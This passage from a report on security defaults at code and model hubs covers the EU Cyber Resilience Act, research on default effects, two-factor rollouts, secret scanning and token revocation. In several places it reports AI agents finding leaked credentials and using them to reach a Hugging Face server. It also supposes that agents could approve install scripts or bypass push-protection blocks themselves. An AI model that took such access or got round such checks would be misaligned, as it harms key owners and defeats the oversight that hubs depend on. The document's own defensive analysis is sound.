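All of this guidance is mainly for organisations that build AI systems, run them or supply their data. A company deploying a coding agent can use the guidance to limit what the agent may reach. A hub, however, didn't choose the agent, can't see its instructions and can't change its permissions on the user's computer. The advice from Singapore's IMDA is more relevant to hubs because it covers organisations that host models. It deals with how a host should protect its systems, but doesn't cover how a hub should treat an agent that presents a user's valid token.

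### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has turned part of the advice into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that sell "products with digital elements" in the EU, which include most software and connected devices, to supply them in a secure default configuration that users can restore. The only exception is for products made specially for a business customer, where the maker and customer can agree otherwise.

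The Act is taking effect in stages. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to SAFECode, an association of software companies. Makers must now report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. They must comply fully, including with the requirement for secure defaults, by December 2027, according to OpenSSF.

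The Act covers only part of what an online hub does. It applies to a product and any remote service from the same maker that the product needs to work. A desktop program that GitHub supplies to developers could therefore be covered, along with the functions on GitHub's servers that it depends on. A website that people simply visit is generally outside the Act, and EU law deals with cloud services mainly through a separate directive, NIS2.

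The Act also does not make a hub responsible for everything it stores. According to the Act's preamble, hosting software on an open repository or through a package manager does not in itself amount to putting it on the market. A company that sells software must still give it secure defaults, wherever it hosts the files. The December 2027 deadline will probably not force Hugging Face to change how new datasets are gated or what a new token can do on its website.

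### How well the guidance fits uninvited agents

Much of the guidance applies easily to autonomous agents. The agencies recommend that makers work out who might attack a product and how, and a hub can include straying agents among those threats. They also recommend several layers of defence so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system, which would have helped in July. Narrow permissions and free logs are useful against any kind of agent.

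The customer's role is harder to transfer to a hub. The agencies leave decisions about relaxing protections to the customer's senior executives, who weigh security against other business needs. This works if the customer bears any resulting loss, but on a hub the loss may fall on someone else. If a hospital research group relaxes the protection on its patient recordings, the patients, who won't have read the loosening guide, lose their privacy. Similarly, a user who publishes a working key to an employer's cloud account puts the employer at risk.

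Market pressure is also weaker. The agencies hope that customers will ask hard questions before they buy and that makers will improve in response. An Enterprise customer of Hugging Face can ask those questions, but a patient whose recording is in a dataset cannot, and may not even know which hub holds it. The case for a mandatory protection, or at least one that the publisher needs a good reason to remove, is stronger when the people at risk have no say. Cable and Steindler's treatment of popular packages is a more useful model here than the loosening guide.

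Warnings apply only partly to agents, because a warning such as a seat-belt chime works only if a person is there to hear it. When an agent is working through a user's account, the warning may reach only the agent, which might treat it as another step in its task. To have a person decide, a hub would have to send the warning outside the agent's session and wait for that person to log in and confirm.

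The guidance helps least with deciding how to treat visitors. Secure defaults limit what any visitor can reach, but a hub must also decide whether an agent may use its owner's approval to access a gated dataset, and whom to contact when an agent does something it shouldn't. The 2023 paper treats intruders as "malicious cyber actors" and software makers as responsible for their customers' security. The July intrusion doesn't fit that division because the lab running the agents was also a Hugging Face customer.

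## Do defaults change how securely people behave?

The official guidance is based on the assumption that most people will keep a protection that is already on, and that many will never turn on one that is off. Psychologists have tested this assumption for choices such as savings plans and purchases, and found it mostly right. The evidence on security is more limited, and comes from experiments with programmers and from companies that changed their login rules.

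### Why security researchers favour defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, sets out the principle of "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access to everyone the owner hasn't admitted. If the owner forgets a setting, a colleague may be unable to open a file, but a stranger can't open it either. A private repository follows this principle, but a public dataset without a gate doesn't.

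Their principle of "psychological acceptability" is that a protection must be easy to use, or people will use it wrongly. The two principles can conflict. A hub that refuses by default will sometimes refuse people who are entitled to a file, and each refusal gives them a reason to look for a way around the protection.

Adams and Sasse (1999) studied people who had found such workarounds. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, they describe security departments that saw staff as careless and unmotivated. Staff did undermine password rules, sometimes knowingly, but often because of how the company had implemented them and because nobody had explained the risks. According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the study took place as the cost of password resets was rising at the telecoms company BT, where staff couldn't cope with the work security policies created.

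Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because following it takes effort from everyone but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If following the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of harm by Δp, and the harm would cost them H, the advice is worth following only if a year's effort is valued at less than Δp × H.

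Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords. Experts advised users to check the web address of every site. Herley's calculation went as follows:

- About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and each was assumed to spend 10 hours sorting out the damage. Averaged over all users, that is 2.22 minutes a year.
- Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, or about 164 times as long.
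- For 180 million American adults online, with their time valued at twice the minimum wage, the checking would cost $15.9 billion a year. The victims' lost time would cost $96 million.

The advice would therefore waste far more time than phishing did, even if it worked perfectly. This comparison excludes stolen money, but Herley estimated direct phishing losses at only $60 million a year, most of which banks repaid.

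The argument needs some adjustment for hubs, where much of the harm from a leaked token may fall on people other than the user. Ignoring a hub's advice may be sensible for an individual user but still leave others exposed, which strengthens the case for the hub to act.

Defaults also change how much effort security takes. If new tokens start out limited to one repository, a user who only needs one repository is protected without any effort. But a protection that interrupts everybody is still subject to Herley's test. Suppose 1% of a hub's users lose control of a token each year and each spends 10 hours cleaning up. The average loss is six minutes per user a year. An extra ten-second login step once a week would take each user almost nine minutes a year, so the harm it prevents to other people would have to justify it.

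### How large default effects are

The best single estimate of the effect of defaults comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, from studies that compared opt-in and opt-out choices. In one well-known case, employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically.

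On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or 0.63 after adjusting for similarities between results from the same article. For yes-or-no choices, the average increase was about 27 percentage points. If 40% of users would turn on a protection themselves, an effect of that size would mean that about 67% would have it if it were on by default.

But a hub can't count on getting the average effect. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The researchers' checks for unpublished studies suggested that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, but they warned that one of these checks is unreliable when results vary so much.

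Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment. They also worked better when people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. This finding is tentative because two raters inferred from each study's design how participants would have seen the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever chose them. If a hub introduces narrow tokens without explanation shortly after raising its prices, many users might suspect a sales tactic and switch back.

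Surprisingly, the effort needed to change a setting made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied that effort much. In practice it can vary a great deal. Chile, for example, went from letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the time people take to decide could explain some of the wide spread in these results. Across four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, the default had more influence when people decided quickly. When they took longer, its advantage was trivial or nonexistent. On a hub, a default would therefore mainly affect someone creating a token in a hurry to get a script running. A company's security team that spends a week on its settings would probably make its own choice regardless of the default.

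Jachimowicz and colleagues grouped the choices into consumer, environmental and health decisions, with no category for computer security. Unlike staying in a pension plan, keeping a protected setting can stop someone from finishing that day's work, for example when a token can't open the right repository. Default effects on hubs could therefore be smaller than the average when the protected setting interferes with work.

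### Programmers also leave security out

Many hub users write software, but experiments on password storage suggest that this doesn't make them look after their own security better than the general public. A website should store each user's password as a hash, a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse, and never as readable text. It should also add a salt, a random string that gives two users with the same password different hashes.

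In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to build the registration and login code for a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely. The other half believed the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use. Within each group, half worked with Spring, a toolkit that includes a ready-made component for secure storage, and half had to write the protection themselves.

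In an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, every student who had not been told to store passwords securely stored them as plain text, including those who had a ready-made component for secure storage. The researchers concluded that good tools are "not enough" if developers have to opt in. The experiment shows that an opt-in protection can fail completely. It didn't test how well a default would have done, because the researchers looked for a popular toolkit that stored passwords securely by default and found none.

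*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* extended the study to 40 students. Of the 20 who received the security instruction, 14 attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not receive it. The instruction was a single sentence and made a large difference, but six of the students asked directly for a secure solution still did not attempt one.

Professionals may not do much better. In an experiment by Acar and colleagues with 307 GitHub users, 145 failed to store login details securely. Neither security background nor being a student or a professional predicted how secure their solutions were. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that only 38% of the developers in another experiment remembered to hash passwords and 14% to salt them. Asking some of them to write a specification before starting improved security only slightly.

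Acar and colleagues also studied cryptographic programming interfaces, the ready-made functions that programmers use to encrypt data. They tested five such libraries in an online experiment, in which open-source Python developers did short tasks such as generating a key, encrypting data or checking a website's certificate. A simple interface helped but wasn't enough, because developers also needed functions for common tasks and documentation with secure examples they could copy. The short online format kept the researchers from finding out why developers made particular mistakes.

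Example code can work much like a default, because people often copy it without changing it. In Naiakshina and colleagues' study of 40 students, everyone who copied code from elsewhere handed in a secure solution. In an experiment by Acar and colleagues, developers assigned to use the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code. The safety of copying depends on the example. If a hub offers narrow tokens but its tutorials use one that grants full access, many users will probably create the broad token.

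Some direct evidence suggests that automatic protection works for programmers. Finifter and Wagner examined web applications that nine professional teams had built in 30 hours each. Protections that the teams' toolkits applied automatically effectively prevented flaws, but the teams mostly failed to use the toolkits' support for secure password storage, which they had to invoke themselves. Nine teams is a small sample, but this study comes closer to testing defaults than the student experiments do.

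### What happens when AI writes the code

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password experiments with AI assistants, using 21 students and 80 freelance developers. They told some participants to use AI, some to store passwords securely, and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction.

Many participants used AI without being asked and pasted in its code, even though they told the researchers they doubted its security. Without a security instruction, they often left the passwords unprotected. Telling freelancers to consider security significantly improved their results, and adding AI did not weaken this effect. Freelancers who used AI and had been told to consider security scored higher than those who worked without AI.

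The assistants seem to have followed whatever priority the developer set. That is a reason to be cautious about leaving security choices to a coding agent, because a user who asks only for working code may get code that works but isn't secure. But the student sessions took place in late 2023, and current models, which are far more capable, may add hashing and salting without being asked. The assistants in the study also suggested code to a person, who could read it before using it, whereas an agent might create a token, choose its permissions and store it without showing the user these steps.

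### Large changes to two-factor login

Two-factor login is the security setting that platforms have tried changing for the most people. The four changes below differ in what happens to a user who does nothing.

| Platform | Who the change covered | If the user did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Google, from 2021 | More than 150 million accounts | Google turned the second step on |
| npm, from February 2022 | Maintainers of widely used packages, in stages | They could publish only with a token that bypasses the second step |
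| GitHub, from March 2023 | People who contribute code, in stages | They lost access to the site's features after a deadline |
| PyPI, from January 2024 | Every user | They could not upload files or manage projects |

Only Google's change resembles a default. The other three are requirements, so their high uptake doesn't show that people accept a protection just because it is on by default. Universal requirements are still rare. Of the 25 sources of software packages covered in *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026), only PyPI and Microsoft's NuGet require two-factor login from every user.

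Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported a 50% fall in compromised accounts among users whom Google had enrolled in two-step verification. Google also required it for more than 2 million YouTube creators. The 50% figure is hard to interpret. Kim's wording suggests a comparison of the same accounts before and after enrolment, but 9to5Google quotes Google as making the comparison with accounts "not enrolled", and SC Magazine's *Google mandatory two step verification cut compromises in half* interprets it the same way.

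If Google compared the accounts it moved with other accounts, the two groups may have differed from the start. According to Ausdroid, Google moved users "whose account was ready". A ready account probably had a working phone number and an owner who logged in regularly, and such accounts may be safer anyway. If Google compared the same accounts over time, the fall might partly reflect other protections it introduced that year, or a change in what attackers were doing.

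Google also did not disclose how many accounts had been compromised. Halving the rate of break-ins among 150 million accounts would prevent 750,000 of them if the rate had been one in a hundred, but only 75 if it had been one in a million. Kim doesn't mention how many people later turned the second step off or lost access to their accounts. The second step very likely helped, because it blocks an intruder who has only a password, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

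GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors the company selected in 2023 for mandatory two-factor login had set it up. Use among all active contributors rose by 54%. The selected contributors had little choice. After the deadline, they got a daily prompt that they could postpone for up to a week before losing access, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub rolling out 2FA to millions of users*.

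GitHub's support figures are more informative. Requests for help with two-factor login fell by a third, although many more people were using it. Account-recovery requests that needed substantial work from staff fell by 54%. GitHub had spent a year on research and design before the rollout and had automated part of the recovery process. It also asked users to check their login methods 28 days after setting them up. GitHub says this helped 25% of users correct a mistake or replace a lost method before they were locked out.

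GitHub attributes the fall in requests to this preparation, so a hub that copied the requirement without the preparation should not expect the same result. *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) describes GitHub's plan to measure lock-outs after each stage, but the company's published results include neither a count of lock-outs nor a figure for compromised accounts. Because the rollout was staged, GitHub could have run a fairly good test by comparing break-ins among contributors already enrolled with break-ins among similar contributors who were still waiting.

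PyPI prepared users for its two-factor login requirement with public announcements, emails and an offer of 4,000 free hardware keys for maintainers of the most popular projects. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024) reports that after seven months, about 80% of users who had logged in since January had two-factor login. Only 140,000 of some 850,000 accounts were enrolled overall, but most of the rest were probably dormant.

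Intruders soon entered some of those accounts with only a password, then added a second login step of their own. On 31 March 2024, PyPI users began to receive messages confirming that they had set up two-factor login, which they had not done. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2024), administrators froze about 174 accounts and found no sign that anyone had tampered with packages. They then cancelled the email verification of 370,000 addresses, so anyone returning to an unprotected account had to prove control of its email address first.

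A requirement that takes effect at the next login does little for an account whose owner never returns, because the next person to log in may be a thief. Hubs that tighten their rules need a separate plan for dormant accounts, such as the email check that PyPI added.

PyPI expected the requirement to reduce emergencies. Its support relied on a very small group of volunteers, who had to investigate every suspected account takeover urgently. PyPI (2023) argued that with fewer takeovers, account recovery would become routine work. But the requirement can also lock people out when they lose their phones. In the forum thread *PyPI account recovery process triaging on halt*, a maintainer whose phone had broken reported waiting more than three months, unable to update any projects.

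By the time PyPI hired a support specialist in July 2024, its backlog of recovery requests had reached four months. PyPI (2026) reports that staff resolved 725 requests in the rest of that year and 2,221 in 2025, and that requests now wait 1.5 days on average for a first review. These figures count resolved requests, and some of the increase came from clearing the backlog, so they don't measure how many lock-outs the login requirement caused. But they show that a free hub may need paid staff to make such a requirement bearable, even though only about one user in 450 needed a recovery in 2025.

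PyPI considers the risk from account takeovers drastically reduced, but it hasn't published takeover rates from before and after the change. Attacks have also continued, and PyPI (2025) lists a widespread phishing attack on its users and a campaign to steal tokens from automated build jobs. It responded to the phishing by asking for email confirmation when users log in with a code that a fake site could capture. A fall in password break-ins could therefore overstate the improvement in security if some attackers have switched to stealing tokens.

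### When people switch protections off

People also resist protections they consider unreasonable. When PyPI announced in 2022 that maintainers of "critical" projects would need two-factor login, the developer of one popular project deleted the code from PyPI and republished it to lose the "critical" label. SoS-VO's *PyPI Mandates 2FA for Critical Projects, Developer Pushes Back* notes that many others in the Python community praised the plan. One protest is little evidence of how common such behaviour is, but it shows how developers can avoid a rule with a popularity threshold by resetting a project's download count.

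Usually people have a more practical reason, which is that the protection blocks their work. An automated build job can't tap a security key, so npm let publishers create tokens that skip the second authentication step. This kept releases running, but it also let anyone who stole one of those tokens skip that step.

Hubs can reduce the damage by offering narrow exceptions. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that version 12 of npm's installation tool no longer runs install scripts by default. These are small programs inside a package that start automatically when someone installs it, which gives malicious packages an easy way to run harmful code. A developer whose project needs such scripts can review them and add the trusted ones to a list, without allowing scripts from every package. If the only choice were to allow all scripts or none, many developers would probably allow all of them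 the first time an installation failed.

### Why a default may not hold an agent

The research on defaults studied people, and it attributes their behaviour to trust, habit, hurry and attachment to what they already have. An AI agent may not respond to a preselected option in the same way. Defaults can still limit agents indirectly. If a researcher keeps the narrow token that the hub suggests, their agent receives that token. If defaults also lead fewer people to leave working keys in public datasets, agents will find fewer keys there.

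A setting that the agent can change is much weaker than a token's limits, which the hub enforces. For example, npm 12 keeps its list of approved install scripts in the project's files, and a developer updates the list by running a command. A coding agent that is allowed to edit the project and run commands could approve the scripts itself when an installation fails, and the developer might not notice the change.

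npm is now putting a person back into the process for publishing. Under its staged publishing system, a program can upload a new version to a holding area, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. From January 2027, tokens that bypass the second step will no longer be able to publish directly. This would stop an agent that had only the token, although not one that could also reach the maintainer's login codes, and it depends on the maintainer looking at the release before approving it.

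The same method would be hard to apply to restricted data. A maintainer may approve a few releases a month, but an agent training a model may request thousands of files in an hour, too many for anyone to confirm each one. npm's new rules reflect this difference by still allowing tokens that bypass two-factor login to read private packages after January 2027.

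## Should hubs block and revoke leaked access keys by default?

Restricting a token's permissions limits an agent only if the agent can't find a token with broader ones. OpenAI's agents found working keys in public places in both May and July 2026, including 14 users' credentials in a Hugging Face dataset. A hub that detects a key in an upload can warn the uploader, block the upload, or revoke the key. Hugging Face mostly warns, GitHub mostly blocks, and both revoke keys in some circumstances.

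### What each hub does when someone uploads a key

Secret scanning means searching uploaded files for passwords, tokens and other keys. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the hub runs a program called TruffleHog on every push. TruffleHog looks for strings that resemble keys and tries each one on the service that issued it. If the key works, Hugging Face emails the uploader. These emails are on by default, but users can turn them off. The upload goes ahead even if the key works, so anyone can copy a key from a public repository before the uploader reads the email.

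GitHub acts earlier, with a feature called push protection. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced that it would be on by default for all pushes to public repositories. GitHub checks each push for text that matches the formats of more than 200 types of key. If it finds a match, it refuses the push and explains why. The developer can then remove the key and try again, or bypass the block. Developers can also turn push protection off for their whole account, but GitHub advises against this because the bypass already allows exceptions.

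A user who bypasses push protection may leave no open alert. GitHub's *What is push protection?* explains that the free, account-level protection creates no alert when a user bypasses it, unless the repository has its own push protection too. Repository-level protection requires the user to give a reason. GitHub creates a closed alert if the reason is "It's used in tests" or "It's a false positive", and an open one if it is "I'll fix it later". Repository-level protection is generally off by default, although GitHub's *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default* says it is on for new public repositories that belong to personal accounts.

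The same block applies when coding agents upload work for a user, and an agent might itself supply the reason needed to bypass it. Organisations can instead require a second person to approve each bypass, which would be a sensible default for uploads by agents.

Revocation goes further than either of these, because it makes the key useless. Hugging Face already revokes some of its own tokens automatically. Ayrey, of the security firm Truffle Security, says Hugging Face does this for Enterprise organisations as soon as someone pushes a token to a public repository or storage bucket.

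Other users can rely on strangers to report their leaked tokens. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes a web address where anyone who finds a Hugging Face token can submit it without logging in. The hub then cancels the token everywhere at once and emails its owner. GitHub's *Revocation* describes a similar service for GitHub's tokens. Hugging Face's service appears to meet Cable and Steindler's level 3 requirement on reported tokens, which the hub did not meet in 2024. A lab that finds Hugging Face tokens in its agents' files can also use the service to cancel them without knowing whose they are.

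Hugging Face did not start blocking uploads in response to the July intrusion. Ayrey, writing after the news broke, says it still emails most users when it finds a leaked key and revokes leaked keys automatically for Enterprise organisations.

### What Truffle Security found in public datasets

Truffle Security makes TruffleHog, partners with Hugging Face, and gains business when companies worry about leaked keys. Its 2026 scan of Hugging Face's public datasets is still worth taking seriously, because the team counted a key only after confirming with the issuing service that it worked.

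The team scanned 7.6 petabytes of data in 187 million files and found 221,303 different working keys in 6,003 datasets. The scan finished without errors on about 670,000 of roughly 815,000 dataset repositories, so the total is probably higher.

Many of the keys gave access to little of value. Of the 8,594 working database logins, for example, a large share seemed to belong to tutorials and side projects, and the typical MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. Others were very dangerous, including one that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, which Ayrey estimates covered 3.7% of the world's population.

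The keys also included 787 working Hugging Face tokens. These were only about 0.4% of the working keys, but they matter most for restricted data on the hub because they can give access to private repositories. Of the 787 tokens, 237 could write to repositories and 70 had administrator powers over an organisation.

Most of the keys had first leaked elsewhere, such as in a code repository, a web page or a chat log. People who build training datasets then collected those sources in bulk, and others copied and filtered the results into new datasets. As a result, 44% of the working keys appeared in more than one dataset. One key that was pasted into a ChatGPT conversation ended up in 1,131 datasets.

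### Who gets the warning?

Suppose a student leaves a Hugging Face token in a script on a public website. A research group collects millions of scripts, including the student's, and uploads them to Hugging Face as a training dataset. TruffleHog finds the token, and Hugging Face emails the research group, which doesn't know the student. If the group neither deletes the line nor reports the token, the token keeps working and the student never learns of the leak.

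Among the Hugging Face tokens that Ayrey could trace, about 700 had been copied into somebody else's dataset, while 63 owners had leaked their own. Emailing the uploader would therefore not reach the token's owner in about 92% of these cases.

| Default | What happens to the research group's upload | Does the student find out? | Does the token still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the uploader | It goes ahead with the token inside | Only if the group passes on the warning | Yes |
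| Block the upload | The group must remove the token or bypass the block | No | Yes, for anyone who finds the original script |
| Revoke the token | It goes ahead, but the token inside is useless | Yes, by email from the hub | No |

Blocking would keep the 700 tokens out of the datasets but leave them wherever they first leaked. In May, an OpenAI agent found a Hugging Face token on the open internet, so a block at the hub would not have stopped the agent. Blocking could still help by making publishers clean their data. The Stack, a well-known collection of code, and its copies contain 51,571 different working keys. Nobody could remove that many by hand, so a hub that blocked such uploads would need to offer a tool that removes the keys automatically.

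Only revocation would disable all 700 tokens. Hugging Face issued them, so it can identify each owner from the token, even if someone else uploaded the file. It already runs a scanner that recognises its own working tokens and a service that revokes any token a stranger reports, so connecting the two for every user would be a modest change. It would also have to search the files it already stores, because scanning new uploads would miss them.

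A gentler option would be to email the key's owner instead of the uploader. This would reach the right person but depend on them acting quickly and correctly. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* tracked more than 22,000 working keys that had leaked on the code hubs GitLab and Bitbucket. When developers tried to fix a leak, the vast majority overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history, none of which cancels the key.

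Even owners who revoke their leaked keys are slow to do it. *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that manual revocation takes around 40 days on average, and more than 90 days for roughly one exposed key in five. In July, the agents were running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers a day after they found the 14 credentials. For tokens that the hub itself issued, the best default is to revoke them before explaining why to the owner.

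### How well has GitHub's block worked?

GitHub counted 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, the year it made push protection the default. The default seems to have prevented many leaks, though clearly not all.

The best outside evidence again comes from Truffle Security. Its *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) searched a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories, taken up to August 2025, and in July 2026 tested the keys it found. The study found 543,699 that still worked, and estimates that the block roughly halves the rate at which recognised kinds of key reach public code.

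However, 51.8% of the working keys were types that GitHub does not block by default. These include connection strings for MongoDB databases, which combine an address with a username and password.

The researchers sorted the keys by the protection available when each seems to have leaked:

- 245,959 leaked before February 2023, when GitHub made alerts free for all public repositories.
- 97,897 leaked over the following year, when alerts were free and push protection became something users could turn on.
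- 199,843 leaked after push protection became the default.

These totals aren't directly comparable, because the periods differ in length and people now upload far more code. The dates are also uncertain, because the snapshot records only when each file last changed. An old key in a recently edited file looks like a new leak, so some of the 199,843 keys probably leaked before the default began.

Truffle Security also reports that the number of working keys per million files rose from 9.54 in 2022 to 11.62 in 2025. Owners have had less time to cancel recent keys, so some increase would appear even if people were no more careless and leaked keys at a constant rate.

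GitHub figures reported by Pogorelec show that the number of public pushes it screened grew by a factor of 2.84 between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and the number containing a key by a factor of 2.59. The share of pushes with a key showed no clear trend. Since the whole period falls after the change of default, these figures can't show what the change achieved. They do suggest that people and their agents have not learned to keep keys out of code after two years of blocked pushes, so a hub should expect to need the block permanently.

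GitHub also reports that push protection stops about 30% of the new secrets GitHub detects, across all the types it looks for. GitHub finds the other 70% only after they have entered a repository's history. None of these figures counts bypasses, so it is unclear how many leaks happen because a developer overrode the block and how many because push protection didn't recognise the key. GitHub could settle this by publishing the number of bypasses for each reason users give.

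Despite these gaps, halving the leaks of recognised keys is a good result for a protection that most users rarely encounter. Hugging Face has the strongest case for adding a similar block to uploads of code and notebooks, because the uploader usually owns the key and can replace it. Such a block would have caught the tokens that 63 owners published themselves.

### False alarms

Many harmless strings look like keys, including build identifiers and made-up examples in documentation, so a scanner can block them by mistake. Developers who keep getting false alarms will soon learn to bypass the block without reading the message.

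GitHub has kept false alarms down by blocking only keys with a distinctive format, but this leaves some dangerous keys unblocked. For example, Google's keys for maps and for its Gemini AI models begin with the same characters. A maps key is meant to be visible in a web page's code, but a stranger who finds a Gemini key can run up its owner's bill. A scanner that checks only the format can't tell them apart, so GitHub blocks neither by default. Truffle Security found 33,343 working Google keys of this format.

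More detailed rules help only up to a point. *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes two GitHub researchers who warn that "each exception risks hiding a real secret". GitHub has therefore trained a small AI model to judge strings in context. An ordinary pattern search first picks out candidates. The model then scores each one using the file name, nearby variable names and surrounding text, and GitHub blocks those that score high enough. The company expects this to more than double the number of secrets that push protection can stop.

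Most users will not get this protection by default. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) explains that the AI check at upload is for organisations that already pay for GitHub's security products. An administrator must turn it on, and each check uses paid credits. The free default is improving too, but more slowly. GitHub's *Secret scanning updates* (2026) lists nine more types of key that GitHub began blocking by default in June.

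Hugging Face could avoid many false alarms by blocking only keys that TruffleHog has tested and confirmed to work. A made-up key in a tutorial would fail the test and go through. A few working keys would also go through, because a network error can make the test fail. Testing takes time, and a large dataset may contain thousands of possible keys. The hub could accept such an upload immediately but keep it private until the scan finishes.

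False alarms are hardly a problem when a hub revokes its own tokens, because the hub can check its records to see whether the string matches an existing token.

### When a cancelled token stops someone's work

A stronger objection to revocation is that the token may be in use. If a laboratory runs a nightly training job with a token that also appears in a public notebook, revoking the token will make that night's job fail. Neither Hugging Face nor GitHub lets users restore a revoked token, so the owner has to create a new one and substitute it wherever the old one was in use.

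That can be a serious nuisance, particularly when the token's owner is on holiday. But if the hub keeps accepting the token, any stranger can use it, and the hub can't tell the stranger's requests from the laboratory's. A grace period of a few days would help the stranger as much as the laboratory. It might make sense for a token that can only read one public model, but not for one that can read private data or write to repositories.

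Users can limit the disruption by creating a separate token for each job, as Hugging Face recommends. Then revoking a token leaked from one notebook stops only the work that depends on that token.

Someone could also misuse the services that let anyone submit a token for revocation. The risk is small, because a person must already hold a token to cancel it and could usually do far more damage by using it. As precautions, Hugging Face gives the same response whether or not a submitted token exists, so nobody can use the service to test stolen tokens, and GitHub limits each visitor to 60 requests an hour, with up to 1,000 tokens in each.

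### Keys that the hub did not issue

Hugging Face can't cancel an Amazon or Google key, and more than 99% of the working keys in Ayrey's scan were issued by other companies. But a hub can tell the company that issued the key, which knows the customer and can cancel it.

GitHub has run such a programme for years. When it finds a partner's key in a public repository, it sends the key to that partner, which decides what to do. Partners' responses vary widely. GitHub (2024) announced that Anthropic would revoke any exposed key and notify the user. GitHub (2024) also announced that Volcengine, a cloud company joining the programme, would email the user "without making any changes to the tokens".

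Volcengine's caution is understandable, because a company's website or payment system may depend on a cloud key, and cancelling it without warning could cause more immediate harm than the leak. But when the decision is left to customers, some keys stay live for many years. Truffle Security found a working Amazon key in a file that nobody had changed since November 2009, even though Amazon is one of GitHub's partners.

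Key issuers also need to be able to verify these reports, because an attacker could send false ones to disrupt a rival. GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* explains that the hub signs each request to revoke a key, and that the issuer checks the signature against GitLab's published public keys before acting.

Hugging Face's page on secret scanning mentions emailing the uploader but not reporting keys to issuers. Reporting them would be the most useful change Hugging Face could make for the other 220,000 keys. The hub would also avoid the hardest judgement, whether to shut down a service it knows nothing about. Issuers would still need to respond. Truffle Security could not contact the owners of 221,303 keys one by one, and Ayrey asks issuers to provide a way to cancel keys in bulk.

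### Hugging Face's promise to retire broad tokens

Scanning will always miss some keys, so how much a missed key can do also matters. In 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder might have obtained secrets stored in its Spaces apps. SC Media reported that scoped tokens were by then the default on the hub, and that the company planned to retire the broader "read" and "write" tokens "in the near future". Waldman, a reporter for TechTarget, quoted the plan's condition that scoped tokens must first be able to do everything the broad ones could.

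More than two years later, Hugging Face still offers both broad types of token. Organisations accept every kind of token by default until an administrator on a paid plan tightens the policy, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*.

Hugging Face has at least made scoped tokens easier to create. *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026), announced on 14 July, lets users choose a ready-made set of permissions, such as "Read-Only" or "Inference". A tutorial can link directly to a preset, so that a reader who follows the instructions without thinking about permissions still gets a suitable token.

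One of the presets is "Full Access". A user in a hurry might well choose it to avoid errors later, and would then have a scoped token nearly as powerful as the tokens Hugging Face promised to retire. Retiring the old types would achieve little if many users moved to this preset. A better default would be read access to one repository, with users adding any other access they need.

### Expiry dates

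A token that expires stops working even if nobody notices the leak. Truffle Security's GitHub study tested keys that had all leaked by 7 August 2025 and found that 543,699 still worked almost a year later. Half of those had been public for more than 784 days. If all of the keys had expired within 90 days of their creation, none would still have worked.

Expiry would do much less against an agent that finds a recently issued key. The July intrusion lasted five days, well within the life of a 90-day token. Expiry also causes some of the same disruption as revocation, although the owner can plan for it. It is therefore best for disabling the huge number of forgotten keys, which revocation might take years to reach.

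npm adopted short expiry dates after an attack in September 2025. A worm, which is a program that spreads by itself, stole publishers' tokens from infected computers and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. GitHub, which owns npm, responded by giving new tokens that can publish packages a default life of seven days and a maximum of 90. In December, soon after a second wave of attacks, it cancelled all of npm's older "classic" tokens, which had no expiry date.

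This may be one reason why Ayrey found no working npm tokens in Hugging Face's datasets, although there were none for PyPI either. It also shows that a large hub can retire a whole class of tokens within a few months if it sets a date. Hugging Face instead made its promise depend on a technical condition, and it still offers broad tokens.

npm's limits would need some changes to suit restricted data. They apply to tokens that can publish, because the worm spread by publishing, whereas someone who steals a gated dataset only needs to read it. A seven-day limit on reading would interrupt training jobs that run for weeks. A hub could reasonably allow a longer life for a token that reads a single dataset than for one that reads everything in an account.

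### Publishing without a stored key

The safest key is one that nobody has to store. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) brought to models a method that npm and PyPI already used for packages. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher tells the hub which build system and project may publish to a repository.
2. When a job runs, the build system gives it a signed statement of its identity.
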